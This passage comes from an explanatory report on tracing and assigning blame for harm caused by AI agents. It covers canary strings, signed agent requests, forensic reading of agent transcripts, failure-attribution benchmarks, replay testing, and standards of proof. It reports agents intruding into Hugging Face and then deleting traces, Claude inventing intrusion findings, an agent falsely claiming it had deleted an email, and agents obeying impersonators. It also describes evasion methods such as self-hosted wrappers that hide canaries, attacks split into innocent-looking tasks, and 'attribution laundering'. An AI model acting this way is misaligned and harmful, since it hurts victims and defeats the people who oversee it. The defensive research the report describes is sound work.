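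The authority could repeat the test with a new secret set. If the two tests were independent, only about four of the million sessions would match both times, but the right session would have only a 62 percent chance of doing so. A semantic match therefore gives the vendor a shortlist, but on its own it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. The detection rates for web pages and hacking may also be too high, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave the classifier more text to analyze.

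Even an exact match proves only that a session received the canary. Someone else's agent might have read the same page, or an employee investigating the attack might have pasted the canary into a chatbot. The authority can reduce this risk by sending a different canary to each visitor.

### When the agent has already stopped

In all of these experiments, the researchers planted the canaries beforehand, but many victims discover an attack only after it is over. They may still be able to use something their own server sent the agent. Chocron and colleagues count any sufficiently long piece of the agent's input as a lexical canary if it is unique within the search window. Ordinary websites often send unique strings, such as session cookies, request numbers and download links with random identifiers. A victim could look up what its server sent to the intruder's address and ask vendors to search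 for it.

In the bicycle shop's case, the vendor could identify the session by a unique string from one of the price pages the model read during the first hour. The vendor would find that the model had then written a program to fetch more prices, but someone would still have to show that this program sent the millions of requests.

The wholesaler would need a copy of what its server had sent, but many servers log the requests they receive without saving the full replies. The string would also have to be specific to one visitor, since many agents could have read the same product description. The server's records would at least give the time of each reply, which would narrow the search. But the search would fail if the vendor had already deleted its log.

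The credentials that helped link OpenAI's agents to the Hugging Face intrusion were a similar kind of evidence, although nobody had planted them as canaries. They were weaker evidence than a random code sent to one visitor, because they may have come from a public dataset.

Semantic canaries are much less useful after the event, because nobody has chosen a secret combination of traits in advance and an ordinary page has the same traits for every visitor.

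### Identifying agents in advance

Websites could avoid much of this searching if agents identified themselves with every request. Many already do so with a user-agent string, a line of text that names the visiting program, but anyone can copy another program's string. Published lists of network addresses are also unreliable because cloud customers share addresses, and an address used by one customer may later go to another.

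Web Bot Auth uses digital signatures instead. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) describes how the agent's provider keeps a private key and publishes a matching public key on the web. The agent's software signs each request with the private key and includes the public key's address. The website fetches the public key to check the signature. An impostor cannot produce a new valid signature without the private key, but someone who intercepts a signed request may be able to reuse it until it expires.

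A valid signature proves that someone holding the key signed the request. According to Meunier and Major, it does not establish who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether it has permission for what it is doing. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that an ordinary script can use an agent's authenticated identity, so a signature also doesn't prove that an AI model was involved.

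The company that signs a request is often not the operator. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* describes "signed agents", which are directed by an end user but have their requests signed by the platform that runs them. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Amazon signs requests from its agent platform, Bedrock AgentCore, with the service's own key and plans to introduce separate keys for customers. The victim can tell from a shared key which company to ask, but that company still has to find the account in its records.

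Delegated credentials could connect a request to a user's account more directly. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes a token that links the agent to its user's existing credentials without revealing the user's identity. Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, recommends that public services and businesses check the operator's signature, check that the user has permitted the exact action, apply their own limits and issue a receipt. An investigator could later use these records to see who authorised an action and whether the agent exceeded its permission.

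In November 2026, Cloudflare introduced Hashed User ID, which lets a website block one abusive account without blocking everyone else who uses the same agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). Cloudflare also announced a coalition to develop open standards for agents to prove who they are and whom they work for.

At the start of 2026, only one of the 30 agents in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, signed its requests. Twenty-one had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI, and six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. By September, Google was signing some requests as an experiment, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, had adopted Web Bot Auth as a working draft. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) cites a researcher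 at the security company DataDome who said Meta began signing some requests around 12 October without announcing it. The researcher still saw relatively few signed requests from Meta at the end of the month.

Stronger identification also makes it easier to track users. Meunier and Major warn against keys tied to individual people and recommend keys that represent a company or a role. Rescorla and Barnes (2026), in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, propose a system that would let websites limit unwanted traffic without tying a request to a particular sender. The system would protect users' privacy but remove the link an investigator needs. According to sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), Cloudflare describes the problem as having to choose two of three properties: decentralised, anonymous and accountable.

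Criminals have little reason to join any accountable system. Meunier and Major designed theirs for honest agents that want websites to recognise them, and nothing stops an operator from abandoning one identity and creating another. *FP-Agent* (2026) describes voluntary systems such as Web Bot Auth as ineffective because some browsing agents don't identify themselves. Websites can't refuse every unsigned request, since requests from human visitors are usually unsigned too. Loosemore adds that an agent working inside a customer's browser may look exactly like the customer.

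Honest operators can also produce unsigned traffic, because a signing system identifies only the traffic that goes through it. The bicycle shop had no reason to hide, but the program its agent wrote would not have signed its requests unless someone had set it up to. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent was already signing requests when other OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face still could not tell whose agents had broken in.

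### The Claude Code espionage campaign

Vendors can sometimes find an attack in their own logs before a victim reports it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group that used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. Over the next ten days, it banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations.

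Anthropic could see how the attackers controlled the agents. They told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests, and they split the attacks into small tasks that each looked legitimate. At the peak of the activity, the group made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic estimated from the speed and volume of activity that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to an attack.

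A victim would have seen only the part of the campaign that affected its own network. Anthropic could compare activity across accounts and targets, and read both the instructions and the model's responses. But its logs did not reliably show what the attackers had achieved, because Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them. For example, it claimed to have obtained credentials that did not work. An investigator therefore needs evidence from the victim's systems to confirm that an intrusion succeeded. Anthropic also could not see the group's use of other companies' models.

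Anthropic named the attackers as a Chinese state-sponsored group, but its published evidence shows much more about how they used Claude than about who they were. The choice of targets and the organised division of work are consistent with state espionage, but other governments or a private contractor might work the same way. The report contains no network addresses, account details or samples of the attack code, and it does not explain how Anthropic linked the accounts to China or to a government. Anthropic may have unpublished evidence, since vendors can hold payment details and login records, but outside researchers cannot assess it.

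Conscia's *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder* explains why the attackers' methods might not reveal who they are. Investigators often recognise a hacking group by its habits, such as its preferred tools or its way of solving problems. If an agent makes these choices, two unrelated groups using the same agent could leave very similar traces. The Claude Code attackers also relied mostly on open-source security tools, which anyone can obtain.

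Conscia, a security company, suggests paying more attention to the choices people still make, such as the targets, the timing and the information they seek. A vendor is well placed to study these choices because it can see the operators' instructions. The language of those instructions and the hours when people approved each step could have been useful clues, but Anthropic published neither. Conscia also argues that naming a country may require combining records from AI companies, cloud providers, security firms and governments.

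### Operators who host their own models

If an operator hosts its own model, every vendor can honestly search its logs for a canary and find nothing. But finding nothing does not prove self-hosting, because the agent might never have read the canary, a wrapper might have removed it, or a vendor might already have deleted the log.

A canary can still help confirm a suspect whom investigators found another way. If police seize a computer and find the code in the agent's saved inputs, they have evidence linking that computer to the incident. If the operator rented the machine, the cloud provider may have payment records and some network data, but it would not normally log the model's inputs.

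An operator can also combine a self-hosted model with a vendor's model. The self-hosted model could read everything that comes from the victim and send the vendor only a rewritten version or a narrow technical question. The wrapper in the hacking experiment, a second copy of a small open-weight model, worked in roughly this way by rewriting web pages for the agent. Since the Claude Code attackers could make individual tasks look legitimate, a vendor that saw only a few such tasks might have no reason to investigate.

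The capability an operator gives up by self-hosting depends on the task. In the hacking experiment by Chocron and colleagues, the agent ran on Qwen 3.5-9B, an open-weight model small enough for a single graphics card. It broke into the practice websites in 46 percent of attempts. Nine of the 15 sites were easy targets, but a criminal looking for poorly protected websites may not need a better model.

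## Which agent or person caused the harm when several took part?

Even after a vendor traces a session to an account, investigators may not know why the agent acted as it did. Suppose the wholesaler can prove that the flood of requests came from the bicycle shop's agent. The owner may have told the agent to hurry, or a web page may have contained planted instructions. The model may have written a program that nobody asked for. If the shop ran several agents, one may have given another a bad plan. A faulty tool could have hidden the wholesaler's error messages. More than one of these may have contributed.

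| Possible cause | Where investigators can look |
|---|---|
| The user's instruction | Messages in the session, with the sender's account |
| A poisoned web page or email | Text that a tool returned just before the agent changed course |
| The model's own choice | The model's outputs, and the absence of any instruction that would explain them |
| Another agent | Messages between agents, and records of which agent started which |
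| A faulty tool | The tool's replies, error codes and version |

Ezell and colleagues add that one cause often depends on another. A planted instruction does harm only if the agent's software lets it through and the model then acts on it. Their example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden commands. Public accounts show that Copilot's filters missed the email, but not whether the model misclassified the commands as the user's own or classified them correctly and followed them anyway. To find out, investigators would need the email, the model's inputs and outputs, and documentation of Copilot's defences.

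### Working back from an action

In *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, Gruber and Hilgert (2026) studied the records left by OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people run on their own machines and instruct through chat apps such as Telegram. They installed it on a virtual machine, carried out one action at a time and saved a copy of the disk after each. They then compared successive copies to see which files each action changed.

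The most useful file was OpenClaw's session transcript. It holds the user's messages, the model's replies and every tool call, with an identifier that links each call to its result. Other files hold the agent's settings, its memory notes, its scheduled tasks and a list of the subagents (helper agents) it has started. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw only renames the transcript, so investigators can still read it. However, OpenClaw deletes runtime logs older than 24 hours.

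To trace an action to its origin, investigators start with the tool call and read backwards, looking for the user's message, memory note, scheduled task or earlier piece of the model's reasoning that led to the call. In the bicycle shop's case, they would go from the command that started the program to the model's message containing the code, then to the owner's request to track prices.

The labels in a transcript can mislead investigators. A subagent's transcript marks its instructions as coming from the "user" even when the main agent wrote them, so investigators have to check which session started the subagent. For Telegram messages, the transcript also includes the sender's account number, which helps show whether the owner or someone else gave an order.

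Gruber and Hilgert then classify each action by how much autonomy the agent showed. The user may have ordered the action directly, or the agent may have derived it from an ambiguous instruction or started it unprompted. If the records don't show which of these happened, investigators classify the action as indeterminate. The shop owner ordered the price checks, but the program was the agent's interpretation of that order. Scheduled tasks are easy to misclassify because no message comes just before them, even though the user may have requested them weeks earlier.

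Investigators need the complete input that the model received at each step, but OpenClaw does not save it to disk. The memory files that supplied part of that input may have changed since. The transcript shows edits that the agent made to these files through its tools, but not changes that the user made directly.

The same request can also leave different traces. When the researchers asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled task and sometimes added a line to a checklist it read periodically. An investigator who found no scheduled task could not rule out that someone had asked for a reminder.

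### What access allows

The machine's owner can do this kind of reconstruction, but other parties have less or different evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. White-box investigators have the model's weights and training data, grey-box investigators have the logs, prompts and tool records of a particular deployment, and black-box investigators have only the system's inputs and outputs.

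In the paper's case of the financial firm and the fraudulent product, the model's provider traces the behaviour with high confidence to poisoned training examples. The firm finds that a suspicious document in the agent's database does not reproduce the behaviour by itself. It reports its account with medium confidence, which is still higher than the regulator's.

The ranking suits that case because the fault was in the training data. In the bicycle shop's case, the developer could not learn what the owner had asked for by examining the model's weights. Even white-box methods give only approximate results in large models, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun treat them as indicators rather than proof of cause.

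The model's full input and the traffic to its tools disappear within moments unless someone was already recording them. The weights and training data last much longer, but usually only the developer has them, so the victim can't examine them. A vendor may also update a model without notice, so that an outsider tests a different version from the one that caused the harm. Dehghantanha and Homayoun therefore call for a verifiable, timestamped record of which version and settings produced each output.

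### Finding the decisive mistake

When several agents work together, the log may run to more than a hundred steps and contain many mistakes, most of them harmless. Researchers have tried to automate the search for the mistake that caused a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark called Who&When, with 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. The agents were trying to answer practical questions, often by searching the web.

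The benchmark asks for the "decisive error". Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. A mistake by agent i at step t is decisive if

Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run with that mistake corrected) = 0

If several mistakes qualify, the earliest counts as the answer. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their first judgements and settled these by discussion. The labels are therefore expert opinions about what a correction would have changed.

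Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4o read each log all at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose the half it judged to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log was best for finding the responsible agent, with an average accuracy of 53.5 percent. Going step by step was best for finding the decisive step, but it was right only 14.2 percent of the time, compared with an average of about 11.6 percent for random guessing. On the longest logs, all three methods found almost none of the decisive steps.

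Later methods did much better. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) starts from the wrong final answer and traces which earlier steps supplied its information. It also looks for loops in which agents keep repeating an unsuccessful action. This leaves at most four candidates, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have saved the run. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with a simple prompt. The table compares accuracy on long logs from one hand-built system and on short logs from automatically generated systems.

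| Method | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 12.0% | 4.2% | 29.1% | 19.1% |
| GPT-4o, whole log (Zhang and colleagues) | 53.4% | 3.5% | 51.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4o, tracing errors (Liao and colleagues) | 74.1% | 32.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, simple prompt (Zheng and colleagues) | 82.1% | 35.7% | 66.7% | 50.8% |

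The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested on only about half the logs. Results also depend on the benchmark. *ASCon* (2026) describes a small specialised model that found the right agent in 81.6 percent of cases and the right step in 63.9 percent, but on a different set of failures.

Zheng and colleagues also found that models may contain more information about a failure than their answers show. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open-weight models as the models processed the logs. For one Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 percent of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in 11 to 14 percent. This method requires access to the model's internals and labelled failures for training.

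Accuracy in naming the agent can be misleading. An agent may act dozens of times in one log, so a judge can name the right agent but the wrong step. In one test on the long logs, GPT-4o named the right agent 59.8 percent of the time and the right step only 6.9 percent. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) concludes that such a judge often blames the right agent for the wrong reason. That might be enough for an engineer deciding which agent to improve, but it would be a poor basis for an accusation.

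An approximate answer can still save a human investigator time. When Zhang and colleagues accepted any answer within five steps of the decisive step, the whole-log method was right in 43.1 percent of the long logs.

Choosing the earliest error is also less suitable for investigating harm. Suppose one agent miscopies a bank account number, and a second agent, whose job is to check the number, approves the payment. Correcting either mistake would have prevented the loss. The benchmark would identify only the first agent, although the failed check may matter more to the company.

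### Running the events again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by running the agents again without it. If the harm still occurs after investigators remove a web page from the agent's input, the page probably wasn't necessary for it. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, make this the basis of a proposed system for investigating groups of agents. They measure the effect of a suspect X as

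v(X) = P(harm) − P(harm when X is removed)

Because a model's output is partly random, a single replay is weak evidence. Suppose the harm recurs in 18 of 20 unchanged replays and in 6 of 20 replays without the web page. The estimated effect is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.36 to 0.84. With 100 replays of each kind and the same proportions, the interval would narrow to about 0.49 to 0.71. Sardianos and colleagues would count the web page as a cause only if the lower end of the interval was above a threshold stated in the finding.

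Investigators can reduce the randomness by saving the model's version, its settings and the seed (the number that starts its random choices). They also need the tools' recorded replies, so that a replay doesn't send real emails or delete real files. But if an agent does something new in a replay, there may be no recorded reply to give it. If the vendor has since changed the model, the replays may not estimate the original probabilities. In that case, Sardianos and colleagues would make no causal claim. They consider the validity of replay the largest gap in their proposal.

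Replay can also fail to find a cause when agents duplicate each other's work. Suppose agents A and B are both told to delete a database. A deletes it, and B finds it gone and does nothing. If investigators remove A from the replay, B deletes the database instead, so A appears to have made no difference. An attacker could exploit this by spreading an act over interchangeable agents, which Sardianos and colleagues call attribution laundering. The same problem can arise unplanned. In the Hugging Face intrusion, removing any one of hundreds of agents would probably have changed little.

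The proposed solution is to hold some agents to what they actually did. If investigators remove agent A but keep agent B inactive, as it was in the original run, the database survives, so A counts as a cause. They would report that this result required holding one other agent fixed. The search stops at a stated number of fixed agents, so finding no cause within that limit does not clear anyone.

Sardianos and colleagues also measure how far the harm depended on the agents in combination:

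ρ = (v(all agents) − sum of v for each agent) / v(all agents)

In the database example, removing either agent alone has no effect, but removing both prevents the harm, so ρ = (1 − 0) / 1 = 1. If A had written the deletion command and B had run it, removing either one would have prevented the harm, and ρ would be (1 − 2) / 1 = −1. A high value does not show that anyone was trying to avoid blame, since engineers often add duplicate agents for reliability.

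To divide responsibility, they use the Shapley value, which averages the difference each agent makes over every order in which investigators could remove the agents. It gives A and B half each in both versions of the example, even though B never touched the database in the first. This is a good reason to report causes and shares of responsibility separately, as Sardianos and colleagues propose. They also cite an experiment in which no formal measure of responsibility consistently matched people's judgements.

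### Records made by the suspects

All of these methods depend on records that the agents under investigation often helped to write. Agents can change these records without intending to deceive. In *Agents of Chaos*, an OpenClaw agent called Ash removed people's names from its memory file and daily logs after a researcher complained that it had published them. Some of OpenAI's agents, however, tried to delete traces of their work after attacking Hugging Face.

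An agent's account of its actions may also be false. Ash reported that it had deleted a confidential email, but its owner could still see the message in the mailbox on the email provider's website. An investigator who relied on the transcript alone would have wrongly concluded that the email was deleted.

A model's written reasoning can suggest causes, but it does not prove them. Some vendors supply only a summary of it. Gruber and Hilgert cite studies in which models often failed to mention the information that had shaped their answers. Even if a model writes that it is following the user's request, a planted instruction may have influenced it. Sardianos and colleagues would keep such statements on file but not use them as evidence of cause.

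One proposal is to record events outside the agents' control, using separate recorders to log every model call, tool use, message between agents, memory change and task transfer. Each recorder would number its entries so that a missing one would leave a gap in the sequence. OpenClaw's ordinary files allow a simpler check. A tool call that appears in the runtime log but not in the transcript suggests that someone has edited the transcript.

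Independent logs have limits too. A recorder covers only the channels it is connected to, and the company that runs it may itself be a suspect. Sardianos and colleagues therefore limit what investigators may claim according to the evidence they have:

- An account based on ordinary logs can only suggest hypotheses.
- A protected log that can be checked for changes and gaps supports a description of what it recorded.
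- To claim causation, investigators also need successful replays.
- To name a responsible person or company, they also need matching records from independent organisations.

By this standard, the OpenClaw transcripts could never support more than a hypothesis. That seems too strict, since Hugging Face and OpenAI traced the July intrusion by comparing ordinary records they had kept separately. The last requirement is easier to defend because neither company could have traced the intrusion alone. Nobody has yet tested the HANSARD design, and the cost of recording and replaying so much is unknown.

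### From cause to legal responsibility

Even a perfect replay would not establish who is legally responsible. In another incident from *Agents of Chaos*, a researcher called Natalie told Ash a secret by email and asked it to delete the message. Ash belonged to Chris and had no tool for deleting emails. When Natalie insisted, Ash offered to reset the whole email account. She agreed, and confirmed when Ash asked again. Ash then wiped its local email setup, which Chris had to reinstall.

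Several people and companies contributed to this outcome. Natalie made the request and approved the reset. Chris had not restricted what other people could ask Ash to do. OpenClaw's developers had built software that could give an agent unrestricted command-line access, and the model's developer had trained a model that gave in to pressure. The harm might not have happened if any one of them had acted differently. *Agents of Chaos* leaves the question of fault open and notes that psychology, philosophy and law would approach it differently.

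Transcripts are better evidence of what people did than of what they failed to do. The log includes Natalie's messages but has no entry for Chris's failure to set limits, so a causal search through it would tend to identify Natalie and Ash, even if a court cared more about the missing limits. For legal accountability, Sardianos and colleagues would consider what each person or company could have foreseen and who could have intervened.

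Impersonation can shift the blame to the wrong person. A researcher impersonated Chris, the owner of an AI agent called Ash, by changing their display name to "Chris" and opening a new private channel with the agent. Ash obeyed the researcher's orders to delete its own memory and settings. An investigator who read only the display name would conclude that Chris had ordered the damage. Checking the account number would expose the impersonation. Chris would then be a victim of the deception, although someone might still argue that he should have set up a better identity check.

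It is harder to judge what a person could have foreseen when one agent influences another. In a third case, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. Later changes to the document led Ash to remove people from a chat server and try to get other agents to shut down. Ash also sent the link to another agent without being asked. If that second agent had caused harm, the researcher's document would have been one of the causes, but the researcher might not have expected it to spread.

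Legal scholars cited in *Agents of Chaos* suggest two ways to hold companies liable. Under product liability, a developer may have to pay for harm caused by a defective design. Under unjust enrichment, a court may order a company to give up profits it made unfairly at other people's expense. Logs and replays could help show that a design contributed to the harm, but a court would still have to decide whether the design was defective. Neither approach is settled law for autonomous agents, and the European Commission has withdrawn a proposed directive that would have let courts presume a causal link in some AI cases.

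## How much confidence does naming a culprit require?

Courts, governments and AI vendors all have to act on evidence that falls short of proof. How much confidence a piece of evidence justifies depends on the quality of the test that produced it and on how rare culprits are among the people or events under investigation.

### Why accurate tests raise false alarms

Suppose seismologists have a test that flags 99 percent of explosions and mistakes only one earthquake in 1,000 for an explosion. If they apply it to 10,000 earthquakes and one explosion, they should expect about ten false alarms and will almost certainly flag the explosion too. Any particular flagged event then has only about a one in 11 chance, or 9 percent, of being the explosion.

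Bayes' rule gives the same answer. In its odds form, it says

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds before the evidence come from the base rate, which is how common a kind of event or culprit is. Here they are 1 to 10,000. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the suspect did it than if the suspect did not. For this test it is 0.99 / 0.001, or 990. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives odds of 990 to 10,000, or roughly 1 to 10, that the suspect did it.

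In this example, a flagged event has a 91 percent chance of being an earthquake, even though only one earthquake in 1,000 fails the test. People often assume that the chance is also one in 1,000, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

The problem gets worse in a search for an AI agent's operator. If a vendor applies an equally good test to a million accounts, one of which ran the agent, the test will flag about 1,000 innocent accounts, so each flagged account has about a 0.1 percent chance of being the right one. Even this imaginary test has a lower false-positive rate than the semantic canaries that Chocron and colleagues tried, which wrongly matched at least 0.2 percent of conversations.

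A flag is more likely to identify the right account if the vendor rules out other accounts on separate grounds before running the test. If only 1,000 accounts were active when the agent acted, an account flagged by the same test has about a 50 percent chance of being the one responsible. The United States had a similar advantage in 1949 because few countries could build a bomb.

Investigators can also get the starting odds wrong. Rid and Buchanan (2014), in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, imagine that Saudi investigators trace a 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to a few Shia activists in Saudi Arabia. The investigators might assume that Iran had directed the activists, even if the evidence did not fully support that conclusion. *Honing Cyber Attribution* proposes estimating how likely states are to delegate attacks to outside groups, and using this to correct false positives from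 technical methods. The estimate needs to come from a good record of past cases, because one based on past accusations would repeat any mistakes in them.

### What a second test adds

Suppose the vendor applies a second test, just as accurate as the first and independent of it. Of the 1,000 innocent accounts that the first test flagged, the second will flag about one. The guilty account has a 98 percent chance of failing both tests, so an account that fails both is about equally likely to be guilty or innocent. If it also fails a third such test, the chance that it is guilty rises to 99.9 percent. In the seismic example, where there are fewer innocent events, two tests are enough to reach 99 percent.

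Two tests are independent for innocent accounts if failing one doesn't make an innocent account more likely to fail the other. Real clues are often correlated. For example, one test might look for attack code in a session and another for scans of other companies' networks. A security firm that checks its clients' defences would fail both. If about 1,000 innocent accounts fail the first test and one in ten of those also fails the second, about 100 innocent accounts remain alongside the guilty one. An account that fails both tests then has only about a 1 percent chance of being the guilty one.

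The account names on the German wiki were also correlated, so hundreds of them added little evidence beyond the first few. The network addresses and the sudden stop in activity added more.

Investigators can look for independent evidence by using different kinds of sources, because an intruder who forges a log file does not also change what a satellite image shows. In the late 1990s, intruders broke into American military and research networks in a campaign known as Moonlight Maze. Investigators started with the computer records, then added intercepted communications, human sources, and aerial or satellite images showing whether suspected buildings had new communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that this evidence let investigators attribute the campaign to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

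These calculations also hold only if the culprit is among the million accounts. If there is an even chance that the operator ran the model privately, an account that fails two independent tests has only about a 33 percent chance of being the culprit's.

### How test-ban monitors handle the trade-off

The CTBTO avoids having to declare that an event was a nuclear explosion. According to its *Waveform data processing and analysis*, analysts first check the events that computers have assembled and remove about half of them. The rest go into a daily bulletin. Computers then screen out events that look natural, and member states judge those that remain.

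The criteria include an event's depth and the comparison of its body-wave and surface-wave magnitudes. *Event Characterization Development and Analysis at the Prototype IDC* explains that the seismologists who designed the procedure included the uncertainty in each measurement so that they could remove events at a chosen level of confidence. An event that might be deep therefore stays on the list if its depth is too uncertain.

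*Statistical Comparison between the SSEB and the REB* (Villagran-Herrera, 2025), a poster on 25 years of screening, compares the bulletins before and after this step. According to its figures, screening removes only about 32 percent of events. Another 35 percent are below magnitude 3.5, which is too small for the criteria, and 19 percent have too little data. The remaining 14 percent meet the conditions for screening but do not look natural enough to remove. About two-thirds of events therefore stay on the list, most of them because nobody can test them properly, so staying on the list is not evidence of a nuclear test.

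States can then apply their own methods. Mulwa (2024) describes how Kenya's national data centre applies several tests in a fixed order, using the result of each in the next.

A vendor could screen accounts in the same way, by ruling out those that clearly could not have run the agent and passing the rest to someone with more evidence. It would need to treat accounts with deleted logs as untested rather than cleared.

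The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988) explains why a technical calculation cannot settle how much confidence is enough. Seismologists can estimate how often a network will miss an explosion or raise a false alarm, but whether those rates are acceptable depends on the value of the treaty, the damage a hidden test could do and how likely the other side is to cheat. People with different views of the Soviet leadership would disagree about this.

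The study also considered the threshold from the cheat's side. It estimated that a network outside the Soviet Union could identify 90 percent of events there of magnitude 4 or more. With about 180 such earthquakes a year on Soviet land, some 18 would remain unidentified. But a government planning a secret test would have only a one in ten chance that its explosion would go unidentified.

Repeated offences are harder to hide, but only if the measurement errors are random. In 1987, when the US Senate was considering a treaty that limited nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, the Defense Department testified that a Soviet test measured at 150 kilotons might, "with 95 percent probability", really have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called such statements misleading. It calculated that a 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or below. The chance that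 two such tests would both measure that low was about one in 1,600, and for three it was about one in 64,000.

A systematic error would not average out in this way. If seismologists overestimated how well the rock at a test site carried waves, all the tests there would look too small. Model fingerprints can have the same problem. If a classifier mistakes a fine-tuned copy for the original model, a thousand messages from the copy may be no better evidence than ten.

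Random errors can also make an innocent party look guilty. If the Soviet Union had exploded 20 devices at exactly the legal limit, the measuring methods of the time had a 92 percent chance of putting at least one at 225 kilotons or more. The study compares this to enforcing a speed limit, where police do not ticket a driver whose radar reading is 58.7 miles an hour in a 55 zone but do ticket one above 65. By that standard, a measurement would have to reach about 180 to 190 kilotons to support the conclusion that a violation was likely.

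The two governments had also agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations, but either could ask for consultations about them. Van der Vink, who directed the 1988 study, later estimated that fewer than one event a year would remain a problem under the CTBT, few enough for inspectors to visit the sites. Governments could therefore respond to a doubtful measurement with a question or an inspection before accusing anyone.

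### Putting uncertainty into words

ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence also known as ICD 203, gives intelligence analysts a fixed vocabulary for probability:

| Term | Alternative term | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
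| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

On this scale, the event flagged once in the seismic example is "very unlikely" to have been an explosion, even though the test correctly identifies 99 percent of explosions.

The directive distinguishes likelihood, the probability of an event, from confidence, which describes how good the analysts' evidence and reasoning are. For example, analysts might think it likely that a certain group ran an agent but have low confidence in that judgement because it depends on a single informant. The directive bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two.

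Confidence is the less precise of the two. The National Intelligence University found that agencies used confidence levels inconsistently because the directive had not defined them. Cable and colleagues likewise give no probabilities for their "higher" and "moderate" confidence in their evidence about OpenAI's agents. Attempts to use numbers go back at least to January 1976, when the Defense Intelligence Agency began experimenting with percentages in two of its main series of reports, according to an article published by the CIA.

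Rid and Buchanan also want investigators to use graded language, because they see attribution as a matter of degree. They divide attribution into three levels. The technical level covers how an intruder got in, the operational level covers the plan of the attack and the kind of attacker, and the strategic level covers who was responsible and why. Uncertainty usually grows from one level to the next. If investigators are 95 percent sure that they have the right session, 90 percent sure that the account holder ran it and 80 percent sure that the account holder worked for a government, they can be only 68 percent sure of all three.

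Rid and Buchanan think governments decide when an attribution is good enough to act on, based on what is at stake. Sardianos and colleagues would instead fix the requirements in advance. They argue that weaker evidence is easy to get and will therefore be the most common, and that letting investigators name people based on it leads to confident mistakes. Fixed rules also make it harder for a government to lower its standards when the suspect is an enemy, though the rules they propose would have been too strict for the Hugging Face case.

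Courts have fixed standards, though they rarely express them as numbers. In most civil cases, the claimant must show that the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the balance of probabilities in England and the preponderance of the evidence in the United States. Some American cases require the higher standard of "clear and convincing" evidence. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which people often take to mean at least 90 percent. As Lin puts it, the criminal justice system seeks enough certainty about a person's identity to justify punishment.

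Legal standards of proof and the probability terms used by intelligence analysts do not match exactly. A civil court could in principle order someone to pay damages on a 51 percent probability, which an American intelligence analyst would call a "roughly even chance".

### When the claimant cannot see inside the system

Even the civil standard can be impossible to meet if the other side holds the evidence. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, tries to address this problem. Injured people have had trouble gathering evidence, especially as products have become more complex, according to the text published by the Council of the European Union (2024). The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law, according to Mondaq's *Radical Changes to Europe's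 Product Liability Rules Adopted*.

Suppose a household assistant agent deletes a family's photographs, and the family cannot tell whether the agent was defective or someone gave it a bad instruction. Under the directive, they would first have to present enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court could then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as logs. Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that disclosure must be necessary and proportionate, and that courts can protect trade secrets by restricting who sees a document or allowing redactions. Courts can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

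The directive also contains presumptions, which let a court treat something as proved unless the defendant rebuts it:

- If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence the court ordered, the court can presume that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court can presume that the defect caused the damage.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect, a causal link or both, provided the claimant shows that they are likely.

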